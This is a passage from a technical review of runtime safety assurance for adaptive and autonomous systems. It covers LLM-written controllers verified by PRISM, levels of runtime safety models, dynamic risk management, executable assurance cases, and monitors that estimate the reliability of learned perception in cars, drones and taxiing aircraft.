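When no existing configuration is suitable, a system may need new control rules. A model checker can synthesise them, but this is slow and the result applies to only one situation. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) instead ask large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, to write general rules, and use PRISM to check the rules before each run.

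In one test, a simulated robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way to each one with probability at least 0.7.

When the robot receives a new map, the software builds a model of it and checks the current rules. If they fail, it tries other rules from a library, and if none of those pass, it has the language model generate new ones. PRISM's results go back to the language model, with examples of where the rules failed. In one case, the required probability was 0.8, and the old rules reached 0.793 and the new ones 0.822. PRISM calculates a lower and an upper bound for each probability, and the software accepts the rules only if the less favourable bound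 meets the requirement. If it finds no acceptable rules, it postpones the run by default.

The language models' rules passed the check about 90% of the time on grid maps the models had not seen. Decision trees and policies learned by trial and error passed at most 77% of the time. Checking stored rules was also 15 to 103 times faster than synthesising a controller for each map.

As in Rushby's proposal for synthesis, engineers trust the checker, not the program that writes the controller. If PRISM works correctly and the model of the map is accurate, bad rules from the language model delay the robot but do not make it unsafe. However, PRISM is much larger than the small proof checker Rushby had in mind, and the experiments used simple simulated worlds with requirements far less strict than those for aircraft.

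### Returning the evidence to the engineers

A system that updates its own model also collects information that its designers could use. If many drones lower their reliability estimate for the same type of sensor from 0.99 to 0.97, the original figure was probably wrong, and engineers should correct it in the next design. *Towards Enriching Design-Time Models with Evidence from Simulation and Operational Activities* (2026) points out that work on models at runtime often focuses on adapting the running model and neglects passing this information back to designers. Each drone may then compensate for the weak sensor while the manufacturer keeps designing new drones around the old figure.

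## How much of the safety engineer's work could a running system do?

ENTRUST fills in the blanks in a safety argument, but engineers write the argument, choose the checks and identify the hazards beforehand. In *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, Trapp and Schneider (2014) considered how much of this work the system could take over. They went through the steps of safety engineering backwards, from the certificate to the hazard analysis.

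They chose this order because moving one step into operation also moves every later step. If a running system finds a new hazard, it needs a new safety goal, tests to show that it meets the goal, an argument based on the results, and a new certificate. A system that only evaluates a certificate needs none of these. Each level has its own runtime safety model, a safety document that the running system can evaluate.

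| Level | What the system carries | What it evaluates | What it may change | Surprises it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate | Guarantees with conditions attached | Whether the conditions hold | Which guarantee applies | Situations that engineers anticipated |
| Safety case | The whole argument and its evidence | Whether the evidence is still valid | The argument, and evidence from repeated checks | Some unanticipated situations that leave the requirements unchanged |
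| Verification and validation models | Test cases and pass criteria as well | Whether a changed design passes | The tests and criteria | Larger unanticipated changes to the design |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Hazards and risk ratings as well | What can now go wrong, and how serious it is | The safety goals | Changes to the requirements themselves |

### A car that loses a sensor

*The Story of Resilience, Part 4*, a 2023 article by Trapp for the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car that drives into a cold, foggy valley. The drop in temperature puts the car's yaw-rate sensor out of calibration, so it no longer measures accurately how fast the car is turning. The car switches to an estimator, a program that calculates the turning rate from other signals, though less accurately than a calibrated sensor.

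Suppose this car has adaptive cruise control, which uses the turning rate to work out which vehicle ahead is in its path. If the turning rate is wrong, the cruise control may lose track of that vehicle and accelerate towards it.

With a safety certificate on board, the car has a short list of guarantees. The list might allow cruise control up to 130 km/h with the calibrated sensor, up to 80 km/h with the estimator if the road is not icy, and not at all otherwise. The car checks which conditions hold and limits its speed to 80 km/h. It has no record of why 80 km/h is safe, because engineers settled that before the car was sold. The best-known example of this level is Schneider and Trapp's conditional safety certificate. It links each guarantee to its conditions by true-or-false logic, and companies have tried it in several industrial applications.

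Suppose the evidence for the estimator comes from test drives with certain tyre sizes, and the owner has fitted different tyres. A car that carries its safety case can detect that this evidence no longer applies. It can then search for another argument based on the remaining evidence, perhaps one that supports only 50 km/h. Or it can repeat the original check by comparing the estimator with satellite positions through several bends. If the error stays below the engineers' limit, the new result replaces the old evidence. The car cannot change the limit, and it can detect the problem only if someone has recorded the tyre size as a condition on the evidence.

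A prepared check is no help if the car's software builds an untested replacement, such as a program that calculates the turning rate from two cameras. With verification and validation models, the car would design the tests itself, choosing which bends, speeds and light conditions to try and how much error to tolerate. If the replacement failed, the car might also have to find and remove the fault, which is often difficult even for engineers. A gap in the tests would be dangerous, because a replacement tested only in daylight could pass and then fail at night.

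In all these cases, the car's task stays the same. Suppose instead that the software proposes to get home by following a lorry closely and copying its steering. This is a new function with new hazards, since the lorry might leave the road or brake harder than the car can. The car would have to identify these hazards, rate their risks and set safety goals, then produce the matching tests, argument and certificate.

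### Flexibility against acceptance

Each further level lets a system adapt to more situations, but Trapp and Schneider expect authorities to be less willing to accept it, because the system takes over more responsibility from people and becomes more complex. They think certificates are the most likely to be accepted, and that acceptance of a hazard analysis carried out by the system is "quite improbable". They also expect authorities to accept a system that switches between prepared versions of its safety model more readily than one that rewrites the model. They call this relationship between adaptability and acceptance a "qualitative estimation", because nobody had practical experience of such systems.

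Part of the ordering follows from how the levels depend on each other. If runtime hazard analysis needs a runtime safety case to act on its results, an authority that rejects the safety case must also reject the hazard analysis.

However, a system can take over part of a level without taking over the levels below it. Trapp and Schneider describe a method by Priesterjahn and colleagues in which a system calculates the probability of hazards, and the damage they could cause, before it changes its configuration. If the risk is too high, it does not make the change. This is a form of hazard analysis during operation, but it does not involve a runtime safety case. The survey's summary nevertheless lists the method under safety cases and shows no existing work at the level of hazard analysis.

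Whether a system chooses between prepared options or rewrites them therefore seems to matter more than the level at which it works. Suppose one car selects between two risk ratings prepared by engineers, and another composes a new safety argument from whatever evidence remains. An assessor can examine both ratings before the first car goes on sale, but nobody can examine every argument the second car might compose. The first car may therefore be easier to accept, although the ordering suggests the opposite because that car works with a hazard analysis. The direction of the change also matters, because slowing down by mistake is usually less dangerous than relaxing a safety requirement by mistake.

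Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, accept the four levels but disagree about which is the best compromise. They consider verification and hazard analysis at runtime unrealistic because both need human intervention. But they think certificates are insufficient because they list guarantees without the reasoning behind them. They prefer runtime assurance cases, which would let one system inspect another's argument before working with it. Manufacturers would then have to reveal how their products work, which certificates do not require.

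As a practical solution, Trapp and Schneider propose combining the levels. Each module of a machine can use the simplest level that covers its adaptations, and all modules exchange certificates. A module that needs a more ambitious level should be small. If a conventional monitor can detect and handle every dangerous failure of an adaptive module, the module needs no runtime safety model.

### Joining at a standstill and in motion

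Trapp and Schneider thought industry most urgently needed machines that connect to each other but adapt only to anticipated situations. Certificates suit such machines because each machine can compare what it demands with what the others guarantee. The machines may also have to check for weaknesses they share, such as reliance on the same satellite signal.

Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that one machine lead each collaboration and be responsible for its safety while it lasts. Machines that depend on no others determine their guarantees first and pass them upwards, until the leader can determine what the whole group guarantees.

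A tractor and baler have plenty of time for this in the farmyard, and if the check fails they simply do not start.

Moving machines have much less time. Suppose two cars approach a crossroads at 50 km/h and detect each other when each is 50 metres from it. On a dry road, braking at 8 m/s², each needs about 12 metres to stop, which leaves about 2.7 seconds to exchange certificates, check them and agree who goes first. On a slippery road, braking at 2 m/s², each needs about 48 metres, which leaves only about a tenth of a second. The cars also need a fallback that is safe without agreement, because the check might fail or a message might not arrive.

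The group can also change while it is operating. Suppose the car with the faulty yaw-rate sensor is in a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other closely under automatic control. It follows the vehicle ahead at 10 metres, but its weaker guarantee requires a gap of 30 metres. Dropping back at 2 metres per second takes ten seconds, and until then the gap is too short for the guarantee. Engineers have to allow for such transitions when they set the original gap. Machines that join and separate only at a standstill avoid this problem, but they still need a fallback for failures while they are working.

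### Risk ratings that change with the road

In 2018, Trapp and colleagues proposed dynamic safety management, a conceptual framework in which a car uses monitors and runtime safety models to adjust its behaviour to the current situation. They illustrated it with a single car. The framework draws on hazard analysis, the last of the four levels. Trapp (2025) gives a worked example in the slides *Resilience Revisited*.

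The example uses the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262. For each hazard, engineers rate how often the car is in the situation (exposure), how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (controllability) and how bad the harm could be (severity). Higher numbers are worse. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the parts that prevent the hazard. In the standard's table, ratings that add up to 7 give level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

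The hazard here is cruise control that accelerates by itself:

| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a pedestrian crossing in a city | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Motorway | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | B |

In a conventional analysis, the worst case applies everywhere. The car must prevent unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for more than one second, and the parts responsible for this must meet level C even if the car never leaves the motorway. In the runtime version, the car uses its position, a map and its own measurements to identify its current situation, and applies level B on the motorway.

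A car can change which parts it relies on, though not how rigorously engineers developed them. If the yaw-rate estimator meets only level B, the car could keep cruise control on along the motorway and switch it off before reaching the city. The map and position data then become critical to safety, because an error in them could leave cruise control on at a pedestrian crossing. Trapp's slides therefore assign these inputs their own integrity level, without specifying which level.

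It is debatable whether such a car performs a hazard analysis. Engineers identified the hazard, rated both situations and wrote the rule for choosing between them. The Fraunhofer article makes this objection to dynamic risk assessment in general, including the 2018 framework: "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". It sorts adaptive systems by what they reason about instead of by which safety document they carry:

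- **Architecture:** the system chooses between components or settings, as when the car replaces its yaw-rate sensor with the estimator.
- **Requirements:** the system changes what it must achieve. A small passenger shuttle might stop whenever pedestrians come close while it is travelling above 5 km/h. In a crowd it could then never set off again, so from a standstill it follows a different safety concept, edging forward while it monitors whether people are paying attention and moving aside.
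- **Risk:** the system itself decides whether a danger is acceptable.

The article finds no existing approach in the last category and describes this as good, because engineers should keep that decision. This classification is more useful than the 2014 levels for judging how much responsibility a system has, since it does not rate a system as more independent just because its rules came from a hazard analysis.

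### Capabilities, risks and a last line of defence

Dynamic risk management, the framework of Schneider and colleagues, combines several of these ideas in one loop. Capability assessment determines what the machine can currently do safely, and risk assessment estimates how dangerous the situation is. Risk control uses both results to adjust the machine's behaviour. In the valley, the capability assessment would reflect the weaker turning-rate signal, and the risk assessment would reflect the fog and the traffic.

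The framework could adjust existing safety rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distance a self-driving car should keep from other vehicles. Engineers fix the parameters in these formulas in advance, which can make the car overly cautious. Dynamic risk management would change them to suit the road and the car's condition.

Schneider and colleagues have working components for parts of this loop, but describe work on the combined system as "just at the beginning". They use runtime certificates to assess capability, and say engineers can develop these to a high integrity level by largely conventional methods. Their proof of concept for risk assessment, SINADRA, uses a Bayesian network (a model of linked probabilities) to estimate how factors such as road layout, weather and the behaviour of other road users affect the risk.

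Risk assessment may need AI-based models, and Schneider and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can make these as dependable as conventional software. They therefore keep a simpler protection mechanism as the last line of defence. Their experience gives some support to the 2014 ordering, because the certificates proved easier to assure than the risk models. But this evidence comes from much the same research group as the ordering, and it concerns engineering difficulty, not an authority's decisions.

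Trapp takes this separation further in the 2025 slides. A "safety player" only protects the car, while a "counter-player" tries to drive efficiently without making the safety player intervene. The counter-player can use artificial intelligence and data from the cloud because it is outside the safety-critical path. The safety player sends it an alertness value between 0 and 1, so it can change its plans before the safety player has to intervene.

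With this division of work, the safety player no longer has to allow for comfortable braking. In Trapp's example, the braking distance it protects falls from 24.1 to 9.6 metres. These figures match a car braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² and 10 m/s². The shorter distance assumes about the best grip possible on a dry road, so the safety player would need a longer one in the rain. The design can avoid the trade-off between flexibility and acceptance because most of the flexibility is in a part that does not have to guarantee safety.

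### Safety cases that a computer can run

Engineers usually write safety cases in ordinary language, often in the boxes of a diagram. A computer can store such a diagram but cannot check whether a box labelled "sensor test results" still supports the claim above it. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard format for assurance cases, solves part of this problem by letting engineers link a claim to the file or model that contains the evidence and include a rule for checking that evidence.

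Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, used this format for an underwater vehicle that must avoid obstacles. One branch of the assurance case concerns the claim that the obstacle sensor provides reliable data. The conventional evidence for this claim is an analysis of how often the hardware fails. The team added a claim that the readings stay within a specified range, with a rule that accepts relative distances from −50 to 50, depths from −10 to 0 and speeds from −5 to 5. The software evaluates the case every 50 milliseconds and marks that part of the argument as invalid if a reading is out of range. It does not control the vehicle, but the vehicle's own software can use the result, for example to bring the vehicle to a halt.

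The demonstration used simulated data because the vehicle was not yet ready for operational trials. It shows that an assurance case can respond to live measurements, but the check is weak, since it would pass a faulty sensor that reports an obstacle at a distance of 30 when the true distance is 5. The system also does not change the structure that engineers gave the argument, so it performs only part of what Trapp and Schneider meant by a runtime safety case.

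Speed and memory are also limitations. In separate tests, the software took 0.1 seconds to evaluate models with 109 elements and 4.1 seconds for 5,689 elements. Even 0.1 seconds is twice the 50-millisecond interval, so the system can check a large case that often only if it limits each check to the few parts that depend on live data. The largest artificial test set did not fit in memory.

The tool did make the conversion quick. An engineer using it took four minutes to turn the assurance case for a power supply into a runtime version and evaluate it. Another engineer, using other modelling software, took 77 minutes. Because only one person used each method, the comparison is weak evidence of how much time the tool typically saves.

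A more recent paper, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), presents Open-DSC, a prototype meant to give the running system more information about its situation. Open-DSC links safety arguments and confidence estimates to a description of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system has been designed and shown to work. The running system can then look up the conditions relevant to its current surroundings.

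*CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors usually report only whether a constraint has been violated, not how likely a failure is. A system may also be uncertain about its situation, since a car cannot always tell whether light drizzle counts as rain. Denney and colleagues, who introduced the idea of dynamic safety cases, address the first problem. In their approach, as Herd and Heinemann describe it, the system updates its probabilities during operation and carries the new values through the safety architecture to reassess the risk.

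ENTRUST and *ACCESS* both evaluate new evidence within an argument that engineers prepared. Methods for changing the argument itself are less developed, although Abeywickrama and colleagues cite one study of software that modifies a safety case when it detects a hazard. In 2014, Trapp and Schneider found no work on systems that create their own verification tests, and the later systems described here still rely on checks that engineers wrote. The prototypes for risk assessment do not identify new kinds of hazard either. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations manage machine learning systems, continuous assurance in safety-critical fields still combines runtime monitoring with human review and recertification.

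## How well can systems with learned components judge themselves in operation?

A runtime monitor has no complete description of a pedestrian, so it can assess a car's pedestrian detector only from indirect evidence. Researchers have developed checks based on the weather, how closely an image resembles the training images, and whether objects move as expected.

### Checking the operating conditions

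In the simplest of these checks, the system compares measured conditions with its operational design domain, which engineers define as limits on quantities such as visibility in metres.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* sets limits of this kind for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a free space. The researchers start from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, use a fault tree to trace it back to events such as a missed detection, and list the conditions that contribute to each event. They divide each condition into ranges. Fog, for example, has five classes, the worst being visibility below 60 metres. During operation, a Bayesian network combines the current conditions with evidence about the detector's data and tests to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, so the estimate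 can fall gradually as fog thickens.

The researchers also refined the limits automatically by training decision trees on simulated drives. Some of the rules make little physical sense. For example, in heavy rain, under certain lighting and at speeds above 57 km/h, they accept visibility below 2,615 metres and reject anything clearer. This probably reflects which drives happened to be in the data, so engineers need to review learned limits before a car relies on them.

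In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) endorse checks on the design domain because a separate monitor can do them with its own sensors and conventional software, which engineers can assure by established methods. But such a monitor does not examine the object detector's output. In one of their examples, a car on a motorway approaches a van with a picture of a bicycle on its rear. The detector labels the object a van from a distance, but may change the label to "bicycle" once the car is close enough for the picture to be clear. This can happen while the road, light and weather are all within the design domain.

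### Measuring distance from the training data

Another kind of check examines the input itself. A common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same images as the detector. It becomes good at reconstructing images of that kind and usually does worse on others, so the monitor can work in three steps:

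1. Compress the current image and reconstruct it.
2. Measure the difference between the original and the reconstruction.
3. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

One measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations but allows for quantities that vary together. Suppose brightness and contrast usually rise together in the training images, with a correlation of 0.9. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1, while one two above in brightness and two below in contrast has a distance of about 8.9. The second distance is larger because high brightness and low contrast very rarely occur together in the training images, though neither value is unusual alone.

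The threshold is a compromise. If engineers set it so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a camera that takes 30 images a second will cause about 18 false alarms a minute. The monitor could wait for several unusual images in a row before raising an alarm, but that would delay its reaction.

Jha and colleagues consider such methods prudent but think they contribute little to assurance, because changing a few pixels can often defeat them. They see this as a sign of a broader weakness, which is that for every image a network classifies correctly, there may be several almost identical ones that it gets wrong.

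### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A distance monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, while the safety case depends on correct outputs. The two can differ in either direction:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No alarm, and none needed: the car detects a pedestrian on an ordinary street | Missed error: the car overlooks a pedestrian on an ordinary street |
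| **Unfamiliar input** | False alarm: the car correctly detects a pedestrian in a carnival costume | Useful alarm: the car fails to recognise an overturned lorry |

The monitor can determine which row of this table an input falls in, but not which column. Lowering the threshold moves more inputs into the bottom row, which catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

Errors on familiar inputs can be very common. *CUBICS* tested an object detector on recorded driving images from the same collection as its training data. The detector missed 1,484 of 4,242 people in clear daytime conditions and 17 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. A monitor that raised an alarm only for fog would have been useful, but fog was so rare that the monitor would have missed nearly all the errors.

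Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, measured a similar mismatch for drones. They simulated more than 5,000 obstacle-avoidance flights and looked for "uncertain" decisions, meaning erratic changes in the drone software's planned path. Depending on the dataset, 11–36% of unsafe states occurred without marked uncertainty beforehand, and 26–50% of uncertain decisions did not lead to an unsafe state.

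The team then trained an autoencoder on the drone's normal control signals and used it as a monitor. It detected 84–93% of uncertain behaviour, and at least 90% of its alarms were correct. It was less good at predicting danger. At best, it missed 13% of unsafe states, and 26% of its alarms were false. It gave plenty of warning, since the first uncertain state came on average about 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle.

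A larger share of the alarms would probably be false in normal service, because the team designed the simulated flights to be difficult. If half the test situations were unsafe, the figures above would mean that the monitor raised an alarm in about 31% of the safe ones. If only one situation in a hundred were unsafe in service, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. The developers also measured their own monitor, so an independent comparison of several monitors on the same flights would be stronger evidence.

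### Putting a bound on the error

A monitor can also estimate how wrong an output might be. Ellis and colleagues distinguish "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from variation in the world, such as the result of a coin toss, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

An estimate is calibrated if its stated error rate matches the actual one. For example, if a system gives 95% bounds for many measurements, the true value should lie within the bounds about 95% of the time. Neural networks often produce confidence scores, but nothing guarantees that these scores are calibrated.

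Conformal prediction is a method for turning a network's outputs into calibrated bounds. Suppose a network estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway, and engineers want bounds that fail at most 5% of the time:

1. They collect 999 images that the network did not see in training, and measure its error on each.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of images and α is the permitted error rate. Here this is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.
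4. If the 950th error is 0.8 metres, the system adds and subtracts 0.8 metres from every new estimate.

If new images come from the same conditions as the 999, the true position will be within these bounds at least 95% of the time. The method needs no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

But the 95% is an average over all conditions. If four-fifths of the images show clear weather and the bounds hold for 99% of those, they could hold for only 79% of the overcast ones and still reach 95% overall. One remedy is to calculate different bounds for different states of the system. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a perception component could pass such bounds to the software that uses its output, so that the software does not treat an uncertain estimate as a fact.

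Very low error rates also require a lot of data. The position in step 3 cannot exceed n, so engineers need at least 1/α − 1 images with known answers. For an error rate of 10⁻⁹, that is nearly a billion.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better calibration cannot reveal a hazard that the model has no way to represent. For example, a well-calibrated bound on the distance to the nearest vehicle does not help if the obstacle is a fallen tree and the system considers only vehicles.

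### Comparing predictions with observations

Jha and colleagues propose checking the system's whole model of its surroundings. In a self-driving car, this "world model" lists nearby objects with their positions, speeds and types. Software usually builds the model from sensor readings. In their scheme, the car also uses the model to predict the next readings and measures the prediction error. A small error suggests that the model is accurate, and the car adjusts it slightly. A large error, which they call "surprise", means that a sensor is faulty, the model is wrong or something unexpected has happened.

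They illustrate the need for this with an accident in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" or "unknown". Each time, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never correctly predicted where the victim was going.

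A system that compares predictions with observations can keep several hypotheses about the same object. Suppose an object is 4 metres to the left of the car's path. Half a second later, a bicycle moving with the traffic should still be about 4 metres away, while a pedestrian walking towards the path at 1.4 metres per second should be 3.3 metres away. A reading of 3.4 metres gives errors of 0.6 and 0.1 metres, so the system favours the pedestrian hypothesis. It can change the object's label without discarding its history.

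The method can also reveal objects that the detector does not recognise. For example, an overturned lorry hides the vehicles behind it, and their disappearance causes a large prediction error even if the detector's training data included no overturned lorries.

When a surprise occurs, slower reasoning software decides how to respond. It can ignore a sensor for a while, correct the model or change the car's situation, for example by moving the car into the shade of a lorry when the sun is dazzling the cameras. The software can also prevent surprises by adding possible objects to the model, such as an unseen car behind a lorry, so that the planner leaves room for them.

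This approach can miss an error that affects predictions and observations equally. Jha and colleagues imagine a detector that cannot see red cars. The world model then contains no red cars, so the system predicts none, and the sensors appear to confirm the prediction. They propose looking for such faults before the system enters service, by driving a few million simulated miles and comparing the car's world model with the simulator's. They consider this feasible because a fault that affects every red car should appear often, unlike the rare combinations of events that would take billions of miles to find.

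Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. Later work extended the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that agreement between several confident sensors and the model's predictions could support a claim of high accuracy, even if no single sensor is accurate enough. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) argues that ambiguity and novelty should trigger closer checking, as well as surprise. For instance, the van with the bicycle picture is ambiguous if the detector gives both labels similar scores.

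### Aircraft that taxi by camera

Some early experiments took place in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme aimed to combine formal methods at design time with monitoring in operation. Its researchers worked on aircraft that taxi without a pilot's input.

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), a neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The safety case claims that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centre line.

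To calculate confidence in this claim, the team built a "dynamic" Bayesian network, one that repeats at each time step. It divides the aircraft's possible positions into nine ranges, seven of them within the two-metre limit, and combines several kinds of evidence:

- the probable position at the previous step
- the neural network's estimates of position and heading
- a separate position estimate, which 280 decision trees make from the same camera image
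- a monitor that reports unusual images

The confidence that the claim holds is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner ranges. The model can also project this confidence two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the system treats the claim as false. This threshold came from engineering judgement about how to avoid leaving the runway without stopping too often. The system uses the results to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

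The team tested the model in a flight simulator, in conditions that neither it nor the neural network had met during development. Asaadi and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity, which convert into these error rates:

| Simulated conditions | Neural network: violations missed | Neural network: false alarms | Bayesian model: violations missed | Bayesian model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
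| Clear, 07:30 | 5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 13% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 15% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

In the first three rows, the neural network had learned from afternoon images. In the last two, it had learned from clear-weather images. It almost never detected that the aircraft was off course at 12:15 under an overcast sky, plausibly because the input was unfamiliar. But it also missed 80% of violations at 11:45 in clear weather, where a check on the weather and time of day would have found little wrong because its training had included clear mornings.

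The Bayesian model did much better, although it still missed a fifth of the violations in the last row. It had the advantage of a second estimate, from decision trees trained on about 37,000 simulated images. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of adding another learned estimator, and does not show that a system can detect its own errors without one.

The 30% threshold also means that the system would not treat the claim as false when the aircraft's position is completely uncertain. Asaadi and colleagues chose a form of model that treats all nine positions as equally likely when the input is unlike its training data. Two of the nine are outside the limit, so the probability of a violation is then 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold. Engineers could correct this by requiring a minimum confidence that the aircraft is in a particular position.

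The team called a safety case with live measures like these a dynamic assurance case. The measures update during a taxi run so the aircraft can act on them, and people revise the written argument between runs.

Collins Aerospace led another taxiing project in the programme. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that engineers could not trace the neural network's code to requirements, so the team surrounded the network with several different monitors. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that the system remained safe despite defects in the learned component. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used a simulated defect. It is good evidence that the monitors could handle that defect, but it does not show how often they would miss others.

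Denney and Pai later moved from confidence in a single aircraft to measuring safety over many operations. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) observe in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that a traditional safety case is not meant to change often, since an argument that needs correction after use was invalid to begin with. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) again use autonomous taxiing as their example and explain what it means for a set of safety indicators to be consistent with the safety case.

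Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing demonstrated an experimental machine-learning system for automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at a NASA research centre. Boeing (2025) compares its automated taxiing to an autopilot and says that pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft. Pilots would therefore make the final judgement of whether the system is working.

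### Updating confidence from successes and failures

A system can also build up a record of how often a component works. Subjective logic is a method for turning such a record into an "opinion" about a claim. The opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann calculate them from r successes and s failures:

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)
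- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W determines how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, and is usually 2 for a true-or-false claim. To get a single probability, the method divides the uncertainty between the two possibilities, normally equally. With W = 2 and an equal split, the probability is (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2).

For example, suppose that a detector has a clean record and then fails twice:

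| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 successes | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| 18 successes, 2 failures | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.864 |
| 998 successes | 0.998 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 998 successes, 2 failures | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

After the short record, two failures reduce belief considerably. They also reduce uncertainty slightly, because a failure is information about the detector. After the long record, two failures have almost no effect. This is reasonable for estimating an average failure rate, but the estimate gives poor warning if the two failures have just occurred together because conditions have changed.

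Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty. Their system examines video frames in groups of ten and computes an opinion from each group alone. It adds the group's successes and failures to the record, then moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the group's opinion. A group without failures causes no penalty.

Suppose the detector with 998 successes then has a group of eight successes and two failures. Disbelief from this group is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.167. Adding the counts gives a belief of 0.996, and moving 16.7% of that belief to disbelief leaves 0.83. Without this last step, the two failures would have made little difference.

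The result no longer estimates how often the detector fails. Uncertainty is still only 0.002, so the opinion now looks like one based on about 838 successes and 170 failures. By the same formulas, belief would return to 0.99 only after about 16,000 more frames without a failure. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their rule departs from standard statistics to respond quickly. Engineers can use its output as an alarm level but should not use it as a probability in a risk calculation.

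They tested the method on a traffic cone detector in a driving simulator. Before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. During the drives, a frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Belief dropped in a scenario with several failures and rose gradually in one with none. In a short night-time scenario, much of the uncertainty remained.

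These simulations show that the calculation behaves as intended. Herd and Heinemann did not compare it with a simpler rule or measure how often it would miss a failing detector. Their definition of success is also generous. A frame counts as a success even if the detector misses one cone out of three, or if there are no cones in the frame. The calculated confidence in the detector could therefore rise while the car drives along an empty road. Consecutive frames are also very similar, so ten frames of the same hidden cone contain little more information than one, but they count as ten failures.

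### Keeping a separate record for each situation

A single record also hides differences between conditions. *CUBICS* divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate subjective-logic opinion for each. It then combines these opinions into an overall figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides the evidence among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it is raining and a 20% chance that it is dry, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

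The researchers first tested the method on 5,000 artificial results, generated for eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain for the rarest situations. Because the data was generated from the method's assumptions, this test confirms that the calculation works when those assumptions hold.

They then used the recorded images, with human labels as the correct answers. As a baseline, they pooled all the results into one record. For the detection of people, some of the results were:

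| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The separate record shows the poor performance in fog, which is not visible in the pooled figure. It also shows higher uncertainty, because the estimate rests on only 22 people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. An engineer could respond by collecting more images in fog or by keeping the car out of it.

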